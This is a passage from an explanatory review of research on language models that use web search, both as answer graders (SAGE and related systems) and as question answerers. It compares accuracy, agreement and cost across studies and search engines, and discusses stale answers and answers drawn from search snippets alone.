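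The step from 0.65 to 0.74 adds both a summary and a reflection. Badshah and colleagues credit the reflection, because it makes the model check whether the evidence is sufficient before accepting an answer. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. Summarising might help by removing clutter, or it might lose information that the reflection then makes up for. Testing reflection directly on the raw snippets would have distinguished these possibilities, which matters for deciding whether a grader should work from summaries at all.

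Going from one round to three also gives the grader new queries, up to nine snippets and more chances to reason, and the number of snippets is probably not the main reason for the gain. In their follow-up, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues gave a grader three, six or nine results from a single query. More results made almost no difference on three collections. On the fourth, PopQA, the share of answers the grader could judge at a fixed error rate fell from 48% to 36%. The models were different from those in SAGE, but the result suggests that a better second query helps more than a longer list of results from the first. Badshah and colleagues also found that SAGE's gains levelled off after three rounds and sometimes reversed, as repetitive or off-topic material accumulated.

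Taking the majority verdict of three closed-book models brought kappa on AmbigQA to 0.61, within 0.05 of a web search with raw snippets. The other closed-book vote took the majority of ten verdicts, which used ten model calls, the same number as SAGE. SAGE still beat that vote by a large margin on AmbigQA, 0.39 in kappa, compared with 0.53 over a single closed-book verdict.

SAGE held up when the researchers changed its instructions. Kappa on AmbigQA stayed between 0.88 and 0.92 with three versions, and two runs on different days gave the same macro F1 to two decimal places. They didn't report the same test for the closed-book grader, though, and some of SAGE's lead might disappear against a better-instructed one like that in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*

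The kappa of 0.91 is also SAGE's highest. When GPT-4o mini graded the other two models' answers to AmbigQA, kappa was 0.80 and 0.75.

### Changing the search engine

The original experiments used Serper, a service that supplies Google results. Badshah and colleagues repeated them with two other search services, Brave and Tavily, and changed nothing else.

| Questions and grader | Serper | Brave | Tavily |
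|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA: one query, raw snippets | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| AmbigQA: SAGE, one round | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| AmbigQA: SAGE, three rounds | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA: one query, raw snippets | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| HotpotQA: SAGE, one round | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA: SAGE, three rounds | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Three rounds beat one with every service, so Badshah and colleagues call SAGE robust to the choice of search engine. Their claim holds for that ranking, but the scores vary with the engine. On AmbigQA, kappa for three rounds drops from 0.91 with Serper to 0.70 with Tavily, slightly below one round with Serper or Brave. On HotpotQA, the grader scored 0.36 after one query to Tavily, slightly below the closed-book grader's 0.38, so the raw snippets had not improved its grading.

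Adding a summary and a reflection to that single query raised kappa with Tavily to 0.62, almost level with the other two services, which gained only 0.06 from the same step. Tavily also gained the most from this step on AmbigQA. Summarising and reflecting may therefore help most when the raw search results are poor.

### Stronger and weaker graders

Badshah and colleagues conclude that SAGE works better with more capable graders. As expected, GPT-3.5 was the weakest of their three main models with SAGE, but the other two fit this conclusion less clearly. Closed-book, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4 on 72% of answers on average and GPT-4o mini on 70%. With SAGE, GPT-4o mini reached 80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 78%, although GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's budget model and Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of Google's larger ones, so using retrieved notes well is evidently a different skill from knowing the answers.

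The researchers also tried four small models that anyone can download and run as graders. Mistral 7B graded GPT-3.5's answers, and three Qwen models graded GPT-4o mini's.

| Grader within SAGE | Kappa, AmbigQA | Kappa, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A model's generation mattered more than its size. Qwen3-4B clearly beat the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B, while Qwen3-8B did better than Qwen3-4B on one collection and slightly worse on the other. The system makes ten calls in sequence, so a weak model has many chances to go wrong. Mistral 7B often didn't follow the required output format, and on HotpotQA its notes grew longer than the amount of text it could read at once.

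Badshah and colleagues say that all four models do better than graders without search, but they don't report these models' scores without search. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.30 on HotpotQA with search, below the 0.38 that GPT-4o mini scored without it on the same answers.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* fills part of the gap with a simpler design. Four small graders judged answers from two models, first closed-book and then with three raw snippets, without summary or reflection. The table shows their average accuracy over TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame) and HotpotQA, with 2,000 questions from each.

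| Grader | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% → 76% | 65% → 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% → 82% | 67% → 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68% → 82% | 69% → 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% → 82% | 66% → 73% |

The snippets added between 13 and 25 points on the weaker model's answers and nearly closed the gap between the graders. The gain was only 7 or 8 points for every grader on the answers of the much larger Llama model, so the strength of the model being tested can matter as much as the strength of the grader. The gain may have been smaller because a large model's wrong answers are more plausible, or because its right answers differ more in wording from the references. Differences in wording could have affected the labels too, since a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was used to label which answers matched the references.

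A larger grader can do worse on the same evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave graders of different sizes identical passages for 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The passages mixed the fact-checkers' findings with material about other claims. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) labelled 186 claims correctly, while the version with 27 billion labelled 156 correctly. When the larger model gave a definite answer, it was right slightly more often, 81% of the time against 75%. But it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model, and most of the claims did have a definite answer. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the result may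 not hold for graders that reason before they answer. With retrieved evidence, no grader did best on all three of the study's datasets.

SAGE would work badly with a grader that often finds the evidence insufficient. SAGE's output has only two labels, so such a grader must either rely on memory or reject the answer.

The fixed-evidence study also tested whether dividing the work into roles helps. In one version, models proposed quotations for and against a claim, a program checked that the quotations were genuine, and another model assessed what they established. When this procedure reached a decision, that decision replaced the 9-billion-parameter model's verdict, which raised the number of correct labels from 186 to 195. Asking the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised the number to 196 at a similar cost. If this result carries over to SAGE, its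 second and third rounds help mainly by bringing in new evidence, and reflecting on the same summary might help no more than repeating the verdict a few times.

### Where SAGE and people disagree

Badshah and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen cases in which SAGE's verdict differed from the raters'. They attributed 32% to faulty reasoning about adequate evidence, 23% to misreading the question, 15% to incomplete evidence, 13% to invented rationales and 7% to conflicting evidence. These shares add up to 90%, leaving ten cases without a category.

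The researchers also read the three queries in each of these cases and judged 72% of them fully on topic and 7% off topic, so finding relevant material was apparently not the main difficulty.

SAGE can find the correct fact and still accept a wrong answer, as it did with a question about the Royal Liverpool Hospital. The awkwardly worded question asked when the hospital opened before its redevelopment, and the answer being graded was 2022, the year the rebuilt hospital opened. SAGE's first search found the correct date, 1978, and its reflection included the conflict. Its second query was "Royal Liverpool Hospital redevelopment opening date 2022". The results confirmed that the hospital had moved in 2022, and SAGE accepted the answer, even though its second reflection again included the point that the question was about the earlier opening.

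The first query in SAGE never depends on the answer under test, but later queries can, because the reflections discuss that answer. This helped SAGE look for games after 2012 in the baseball example, but in the Liverpool example it led the search towards pages that supported the mistake.

In the example of incomplete evidence, the answer said that the actor Donnie Yen had won a wushu tournament several times, and the raters accepted it. SAGE returned "False" because its summary contained nothing about tournaments.

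Some of the disagreements are less clearly errors by SAGE. Asked who first communicated by wireless telegraphy, a model answered Guglielmo Marconi, and the raters accepted it. SAGE rejected the answer after finding earlier demonstrations, including one by Jagadish Chandra Bose in 1895. Badshah and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, but a historian might also question the answer. Their example of an invented rationale doesn't seem to contain an error. Asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, a model answered Sarah Michelle Gellar. SAGE found that it was Laurie Metcalf and returned "False", which looks correct, yet the paper lists the case as a wrongly rejected answer. Given examples like these, the percentages are best treated as a rough guide.

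SAGE also has no way to weigh the credibility of its sources. The reflections can detect a disagreement between two sources and trigger another search. But if several sources repeat the same false or outdated statement, there is no disagreement to detect, and SAGE will treat the repetition as confirmation.

### Cost, speed and searching only when unsure

At April 2026 prices, grading one answer with GPT-4o mini cost about $0.0043, or $1.28 for 300 answers. The three searches account for roughly $0.003 of that and the ten model calls for the rest. SAGE took an average of 26.3 seconds per answer, of which the searches took only 3.1. A closed-book verdict took 1.7 seconds, and a verdict from one query with raw snippets took 3.2 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a test set, where a program can grade many answers at once, but users would notice it in a chatbot that checked each reply before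 showing it.

These figures come from models that are being retired. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* gives September 24, 2025 as the retirement date of Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for GPT-4, which served as the point of comparison, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. Newer models know more and follow instructions better, so both the closed-book scores and the scores with search would probably be higher today. It is unclear whether the difference between them would be larger or smaller.

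One way to save money is to search only when the grader is unsure, as the system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* does. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "True", its uncertainty is

U = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. The closed-book verdict and the verdict after searching each have their own threshold for U. To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues used half of their labelled answers. They looked for the pair that allowed the most verdicts while keeping a cautious estimate of the error rate, an upper confidence limit, below a chosen maximum. Strictly, the statistical guarantee covers thresholds fixed in advance and not the best pair out of many. In the tests on the other half of the answers, though, the average error rate stayed within the limit for every combination of models and questions.

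On TriviaQA, a stronger grader needed fewer searches. With a permitted error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B could judge 45% of Qwen3-8B's answers without searching, whereas Qwen3-4B could judge only 9%. On NQ-Open, where memory was less help, search made most of the verdicts possible. Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of its own answers without search and 82% with it. For the Llama model's answers to the same questions, the share rose from 22% to 47%.

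When Badshah and colleagues tightened the error limit to 5%, no grader could judge more than 21% of the answers in any collection, even with search, and in many cases the system abstained on nearly every answer.

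## How much search adds for small and large question-answering models

A model can also search before it answers a question. Researchers usually measure the effect by grading the model's answers against reference answers, with and without search. If search helps small models more than large ones, a small model with a search tool might be as accurate as a much larger one.

### Google Search and the Gopher models

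In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) tested this on six models from DeepMind's Gopher family, with 44 million, 117 million, 400 million, 1 billion, 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. They put worked examples before each question, a method called few-shot prompting, rather than retraining the models. Each prompt had 15 examples, each with a paragraph of evidence, a question and its answer, followed by a new paragraph and a question for the model to answer.

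To gather evidence, a program sent the question to Google word for word, took the full text of the top 20 pages and cut it into six-sentence paragraphs. It kept the 50 paragraphs whose wording was closest to the question. The model then wrote four answers from each paragraph separately, 200 in all, and a scoring rule picked one.

The simplest rule picks the answer a with the highest p(a | q, e), the probability that the model gives that answer after reading the question q and the paragraph e. This rule got worse once there were too many paragraphs, probably because the model was overconfident about anything it could copy from the text. For example, one test question is how many episodes the second season of *Breaking Bad* has, and a model reading a paragraph about the first season might be very sure the answer is "seven".

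Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also calculated the reverse, p(q | a, e), the probability of the question given the paragraph and the answer. A paragraph about the first season makes a question about the second improbable, so "seven" scores lower. Their best rule combined both probabilities with several related ones, using weights tuned on a tenth of the data.

The table shows the accuracy of the largest model. NQ-Open (NQ) and HotpotQA need short answers, which had to match a reference exactly. FEVER is a set of claims to label, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater. For FEVER and StrategyQA, the model chose between fixed labels, so "best of 200" means combining its choices over 50 paragraphs. The last column is for a model that received the correct passage from the dataset.

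| Questions | Closed-book, one answer | Search, one answer | Closed-book, best of 200 | Search, best of 200 | Correct passage given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 21.7% | 23.1% | 25.8% | 38.4% | 61.7% |
| HotpotQA | 20.7% | 24.5% | 21.2% | 30.3% | 54.8% |
| FEVER | 44.5% | 52.2% | 44.5% | 57.2% | 66.6% |
| StrategyQA | 61.0% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 80.4% |

Search added only 1.4 points on NQ with a single answer, but 12.6 points with 200 answers to choose from, which removes 17% of the errors. Most of the benefit on NQ therefore depended on reading many paragraphs and choosing well among the answers. Google usually found a correct answer, which appeared in at least one of the 50 paragraphs for 85% of the NQ questions. Some of the shortfall must also come from the exact-match scoring.

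Two smaller models with search beat the 280-billion-parameter model without it. The 7-billion-parameter model did so on both NQ and HotpotQA, and the 1-billion-parameter model did so on NQ. On NQ, the 7-billion-parameter model needed only five retrieved paragraphs. Even counting the computation for writing and scoring many answers, it could use less computation per question than the large model.

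On FEVER and StrategyQA, search helped little for models below 7 billion parameters, which scored close to chance without it. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute this to how much reasoning the questions need. On NQ, 89% of the largest model's answers appeared word for word in the evidence, so a small model can answer many questions by copying. Copying is less useful for a StrategyQA question about sloths watching *Scrubs*, because no web page is likely to state the answer.

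On 80 questions about events after the model's training data ended, search raised accuracy only from 15.8% to 22.4%, or about five more correct answers. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect the gain was small because what the model had learned in training interfered with its use of the search results.

### When search results mislead the model

The Gopher models saw one paragraph at a time, and the scoring rule could throw out an answer based on a bad paragraph. Many later systems put several results into the prompt together, so the model has to ignore the irrelevant ones. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2023) tested how well models do this in *SAIL*, using titles and snippets from DuckDuckGo or passages from Wikipedia. They also trained a model, SAIL-7B, to tell useful results from distracting ones. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and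 school science. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 44.5% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 40.9% | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| SAIL-7B | 49.5% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

With search, the two weakest models gained a few points of accuracy and the strongest lost up to one. A one-point loss could be chance, but the pattern makes sense because a model that already knows the answer gains nothing from search results and can still answer wrongly after reading them.

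Search results did harm more clearly when the models wrote their own responses to 80 open-ended requests, lowering the scores of Vicuna-7B and of a LLaMA-7B trained on GPT-4's responses. Search results had helped Vicuna-7B on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because four or five fixed options leave little room for irrelevant text to get into the answer. However, the open-ended scores measure general quality rather than accuracy. GPT-4 assigned them without searching, comparing each response with one it had written itself.

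To train SAIL-7B, Luo and colleagues attached search results to most of 52,000 instructions. Before each response, they inserted a sentence labeling each result as informative or distracting. A small model chose the labels by checking whether each result agreed with the desired response. On the open-ended requests, search raised SAIL-7B from 84% to 90% of GPT-4's score. On the multiple-choice questions, search with DuckDuckGo added only 1.2 points, less than the 2.7 it added for the original LLaMA-7B.

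Which search results count as distracting isn't always clear. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT read three search results and accepted a claim that the planet has warmed more slowly than climate models forecast. SAIL-7B rejected the claim, relying on an article about a study that found warming might cross critical thresholds sooner than earlier models predicted. It dismissed as distracting a result about corrected projections that show less warming. Luo and colleagues count SAIL-7B's verdict as correct, but neither result compares past forecasts with measured temperatures, so it's hard to see why only one of them is informative.

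Recent models still have trouble with pages that are on topic but wrong. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a newsletter article about a test of models with web search, such pages were the second most common cause of error, at 32.7%. When questions contained false premises, Grok 4 answered 70% correctly and GPT-5 19%, barely better than picking one of the six options at random.

### Two models of similar size

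In July 2026, Mosolova and Seddah published *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, a test of 8,640 French quiz questions with four options each. The questions cover 288 topics, from geography to the career of John McEnroe. In a preliminary experiment, they gave two open models a DuckDuckGo search tool. Accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.51 to 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Search removed 60% of Qwen's errors and 24% of Llama's.

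Guessing doesn't explain the gap. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing, which makes every absolute gain look smaller than it is. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, correcting for guessing multiplies both the gain and the remaining errors by 4/3, so the shares of errors that search removes stay at 60% and 24%.

The two models are nearly the same size, and Llama was slightly more accurate without search. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that the difference comes from how well each model writes search queries, and that Qwen may benefit from being newer and from special training in tool use. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the experiment whether a model writes poor queries or reads the results badly.

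Some of the gain could come from a change in format rather than from search, if the scores without search came from the main part of the study. In that part, the researchers scored a model by the probability it gave to each option, without any conversation, whereas a model has to write messages to use a search tool. The questions also come from a free quiz website, so a search may sometimes have found the quiz itself.

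Even so, 0.79 is higher than the best score without search, which was 0.72 among the study's 30 models, including two with 70 billion parameters. The 2022 result, in which a small model with search beat a much larger one without it, seems to hold for modern models too.

### Training a model to search from the start

Most developers teach a model to search only after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) taught models to search during pretraining. They used a small model to insert search queries into ordinary web text where a search could help predict what came next, then added the search results. They trained models to predict the original text and the queries, but not the results. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on plain text with the same amount of computation.

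The table shows average accuracy on eight collections of questions, with Tavily as the search service. The conventional models received the same queries and results as the search-native ones.

| Parameters | Search-native, no search | Search-native, with search | Conventional, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.8% | 24.8% | 7.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 13.5% | 30.3% | 18.6% |
| 3.3 billion | 14.6% | 32.0% | 23.9% |

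Search raised the search-native models' scores by 16.0, 16.8 and 17.4 points, so size made little difference to the gain. It made a large difference to how well the conventional models used the results. The smallest conventional model scored lower with search than the search-native model did without it, although the unfamiliar format of the results may have been part of the reason.

Later training closed much of this gap. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on about 53,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of them from sets to which they had added searches. The search-native models' lead then shrank from 17.3 to 3.8 points at the smallest size and from 8.1 to 2.5 at the largest. (The scoring method also changed, so the accuracies themselves aren't comparable before and after, but the leads give a fair idea.)

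They also replaced each fine-tuned model's queries with queries from a much stronger model, Qwen3-30B, which the French test did not do. The conventional models gained more from the swap, so their own queries had been worse. With equally good queries, the search-native models were still ahead at the two smaller sizes, but the conventional model did better at 3.3 billion parameters. A model can therefore be good at writing queries but not at reading results, or the reverse.

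The averages combine very different results from different datasets. On TriviaQA, where one search often finds the answer, search raised accuracy from 12.2% to 59.2% for the smallest model and from 31.3% to 74.5% for the largest. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, search raised the largest model's accuracy by less than 2 points and lowered the smallest model's from 25.2% to 20.3%.

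On TriviaQA, comparing model sizes by points gained can also be misleading, because a model that starts with fewer errors has less room to improve. The smallest model gained 47 points and the largest 43, but search removed 54% of the smallest model's errors and 63% of the largest's.

With search, the 400-million-parameter model scored slightly higher on average than SmolLM3-3B did without it (24.8% against 23.6%), although SmolLM3-3B is more than seven times as large and took about 6,700 times as much computation to pretrain. The margins of error overlap, so the two are roughly tied. The smaller model did much better on questions about obscure people and things but worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

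Neither kind of model did well on facts that change, although memory is least useful for these questions and search might have been expected to help more. After fine-tuning, the largest search-native model with search correctly answered 40% of FreshQA's questions about permanent facts, 22% of those about slowly changing facts and 10% of those about fast-changing ones.

Search-native training also has a drawback. When the researchers altered the evidence, for example by changing Albert Einstein's year of birth from 1879 to 1889, the search-native models followed it more readily than the conventional ones did. The more a model relies on the pages it retrieves, the more its accuracy depends on whether those pages are correct.

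### Frontier models with the same search engine

Commercial chatbots usually come with their own search systems, so a comparison between them reflects the quality of both the model and its search engine. FACTS Search, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gives every model the same search tool, the Brave Search API, with the same description of it. Each model chooses its search queries and when to stop searching. Gemini 2.0 Flash then grades the answer against a reference answer.

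Most of the 1,884 questions take several steps to answer. For one kind, Google's researchers replaced a name with a description, so a question about John Lennon's birthplace would become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. The table gives results for 11 of the 15 models. The closed-book scores come from a different set of questions, FACTS Parametric, so subtracting them from the search scores wouldn't give the gain from search.

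| Model | Closed-book, other questions | With search | With search, when it attempted an answer | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 87.6% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 75.3% | 79.6% | 4.5 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 74.8% | 80.7% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 73.2% | 88.2% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 87.5% | 4.0 |
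| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 64.6% | 67.1% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 73.1% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 62.4% | 71.7% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 60.0% | 76.5% | 3.4 |

The gap between GPT-5 and its cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, was 40 points on the closed-book questions and 10 with search. For Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, the gaps were 43 and 8 points. Part of GPT-5 mini's closed-book gap arose because it declined to answer 68% of the questions. With search, GPT-5 mini did slightly better than GPT-5 when counting only the questions it attempted. As with the Gopher models, search made up for a good deal of missing knowledge.

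The models that answered best from memory were not always the best with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of the 15 models on the closed-book questions, behind Gemini 3 Pro, but with search it scored below GPT-5 mini. Searching more often didn't help much. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer searches than most and came first, while Grok 4 Fast made the most and scored 16 points lower. The ranking also depends on how one treats abstentions. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 17% of the questions and was right on 88.2% of the rest, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

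Giving every model the same search engine doesn't completely isolate search skill, because what a model already knows still affects its results. For example, a model that remembers whom Yoko Ono married can skip a step.

The choice of questions affects the calculated gain even more. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search. Its score without search on the remaining questions is therefore zero by design, and its 60.0% with search looks like a gain of 60 points. Before applying this filter, the researchers had tested earlier Gemini models on the questions with replaced names. Those models scored 30% without search and 38% with it, a gain of 8 points.

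Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without search and 80 with it, a gain of 30 points. If the researchers filter out the 50 it already answered correctly, its score goes from 0 to 30 out of 50, a gain of 60 points. Search removes 60% of the errors in both cases. These figures assume that search never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which the filtered test can't check because it leaves out the only questions where that could happen. A model that is often misled by distracting results, like some in the *SAIL* experiments, would therefore look better on a filtered test than in ordinary use.

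Google built the test and makes the winning model, so Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends treating the rankings with caution. Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle in charge of the private questions and the testing, but Google also owns Kaggle. However, the researchers drew some of the questions only from those that a Gemini model had failed even with search, which would tend to lower Gemini's scores.

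OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, publishes a leaderboard that includes newer models. It reverses the FACTS design by holding the model fixed and varying the search provider and the number of searches allowed. The test, WideSearch, has 200 tasks that require whole tables of facts. In August 2026 the best combination was GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns, which scored 84.0% on individual table entries. The same model could score differently with another search provider or a lower limit.

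## Checking outdated claims with identical search results

Models that share a search engine, as in FACTS Search, still write their own queries and so read different results. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) instead stored ten search results for each fact and gave every model the same ten, whatever query it wrote. All the facts had changed recently, so a model that relied on memory was likely to give a stale answer, one that used to be true.

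### Facts that changed after training

The study's 225 facts all changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers reported. The study also left out changes announced before February 1, because a model could have learned of them in training. The facts cover new clauses in US drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior company officers (13) and the cancer classifications of chemicals (8).

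Each fact gave two claims, one true and one outdated. For example, "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF" was true, and the same sentence with Manchester City was outdated. The model received one claim and the current date, and had to label the claim accurate or inaccurate, or reply that it could not verify it. Because half the claims were true, a model that labeled every claim inaccurate would score only 50%.

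The researchers also asked open questions, such as which club Silva plays for, and gave the models fact sheets in which one line was out of date. They used about 120 facts that had not changed as a control.

### Ten results and a cautious marker

The results came from Brave Search and covered 223 of the 225 facts. For 62 facts, the page with the correct answer was missing from the top ten, so the researchers inserted it at a random position. Ordinary search does not guarantee that this page will appear. A model could open up to five pages per question.

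The researchers tested seven configurations: GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and six that used open models, including Google's gemma-4-31b with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also ran Luna with OpenAI's own web search.

A program graded the answers it could settle by matching text. Another language model could pass any of the remaining answers, but only if it quoted supporting words that a program then found on the page. It could not fail an answer, so people made all the other unfavourable judgements, and they graded 4,108 answers by hand in total. When they regraded 31 cases blind, they gave the same label in 28. They also checked 194 of the model's passes and disagreed with 13, so the reported failure rates may be slightly too low.

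### Gains from search, and two cautions

The table shows accuracy on the paired claims. The numbers in brackets are how many claims the model gave a verdict on. The last column shows the share of searches, across all the study's tasks, after which the model opened no page.

| Model | Parameters | Closed-book | With search | Gain (points) | Errors removed | Opened no page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
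| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 51.0% (251) | 93.1% (423) | 42.1 | 86% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 52.1% (340) | 92.4% (434) | 40.3 | 84% | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 53.6% (194) | 93.8% (385) | 40.2 | 87% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | undisclosed | 54.6% (337) | 89.6% (432) | 35.0 | 77% | 9.9% |
| gemma-4-31b | 31 billion | 45.7% (258) | 77.2% (351) | 31.5 | 58% | 64.6% |
| gemma-4-31b, reasoning | 31 billion | 47.6% (290) | 77.5% (374) | 30.0 | 57% | 56.5% |
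| qwen3-8b | 8 billion | 58.4% (221) | 85.4% (355) | 27.0 | 65% | 76.0% |

Model size alone does not explain the gains. With 21 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b gained 40.3 points, about as much as a model fifteen times its size and almost 9 points more than gemma-4-31b. The four configurations that usually opened pages gained 35 to 42 points, and the other three gained 27 to 32. But seven configurations, two of which use the same model, are too few to show whether opening pages explains the difference.

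Qwen3-8b had the smallest gain but removed a larger share of its errors than Gemma did, so the size of the gain does not reliably show which model used search worst.

These gains leave out abstentions, so each model's two scores cover different claims. GLM-5.3-Flash gave a verdict on 194 claims closed-book and on 385 with search. Abstaining is useful when the alternative is a guess, but it limits the closed-book score to the claims the model judged. Counting correct verdicts avoids this problem and changes the order of the models with the smallest gains. Qwen3-8b gained 174 correct verdicts, rising from 129 to 303, while gemma-4-31b gained 153, rising from 118 to 271.

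The gains are also large because the researchers picked facts that the models could not have learned, which left the closed-book scores close to the 50% that guessing would give. The figures therefore show how much search helps with recent changes, but they are weak evidence of how much it would help with an ordinary mix of questions.

### Answers from snippets alone

Walters and colleagues sorted each model's answers by how much it had read, using its record of searches and page openings. Across all seven configurations, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were stale (87 of 1,366). When the model opened a page and cited it, 1.3% were stale (8 of 632). When it opened a page but did not cite it, 1.7% were stale, so opening a page seems to matter more than citing it.

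The difference was much larger in sports. Among the open models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about athletes' clubs were stale, compared with 2.1% of answers that cited an opened page. The 2.1% is one stale answer out of 48, so the true rate could easily be several times higher, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

On August 8, 2026, the researchers asked Luna, which was using OpenAI's own search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search for his name, restricted to PayPal's main website. It received 18 results, opened none of them, and replied that the claim was accurate, citing an outdated article on the company's site. But PayPal (2026) had announced on February 3 that Enrique Lores would take over on March 1.

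Luna's query made the mistake more likely. Like a search for Hernández's perfect game, it contained the name from the claim, and the restriction probably excluded the announcement, which PayPal published on a separate corporate site. Opening the article Luna cited would not have helped, because the article was out of date.

Other systems also cite pages they haven't opened. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had models write research reports with web search. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The extracts Luna relied on had a median length of 585 characters, roughly a short paragraph.

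### What the snippets contained

Whether snippets are enough depends heavily on the subject. The table shows how often at least one snippet for a fact contained the current value and how often at least one contained the outdated value. It excludes the pages the researchers inserted.

| Subject | Current value in a snippet | Outdated value in a snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91% (39 of 43) | 53% (23 of 43) |
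| Company finances | 90% (45 of 50) | 44% (22 of 50) |
| Athletes' clubs | 72% (34 of 47) | 70% (33 of 47) |
| Company officers | 69% (9 of 13) | 62% (8 of 13) |
| Chemicals | 50% (4 of 8) | 13% (1 of 8) |
| Drug labels | 8% (5 of 62) | 0% (0 of 62) |

The athletes' snippets mentioned the old club about as often as the new one. The counts imply that both clubs appeared for at least 20 of the 47 athletes, so the model had to work out which was current. This conflict probably explains much of the high stale rate in sports.

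Drug labels are long, and a search engine's snippet rarely includes a newly added clause. A model that reads only snippets will usually find nothing about the change and must abstain, guess or open the label.

Snippets can be enough when there are plenty of good ones. Luna judged 97.5% of the claims correctly with OpenAI's own search, compared with 89.6% with the fixed menu, even though it opened no page in 53.6% of cases, far more often than with the menu. OpenAI's search returned an average of 23 results at a time, and Luna could change its query. With the fixed menu, Luna had to judge some outdated claims from pages it had opened while checking the true version. Opening pages more often with the menu didn't make up for these differences.

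### Does reading the page prevent the error?

The link between snippets and stale answers could have other causes. Qwen3-8b relied on snippets more than any other model and was also the smallest, so its mistakes would raise the snippet-only error rate even if opening pages made no difference. Models may also open pages more often for some kinds of fact than for others.

To test the cause directly, Walters and colleagues took 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs and changed only the evidence. The models received no evidence, the usual search menu, or the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how many outdated claims each model accepted. The totals vary because some replies were empty or unusable.

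| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search menu | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

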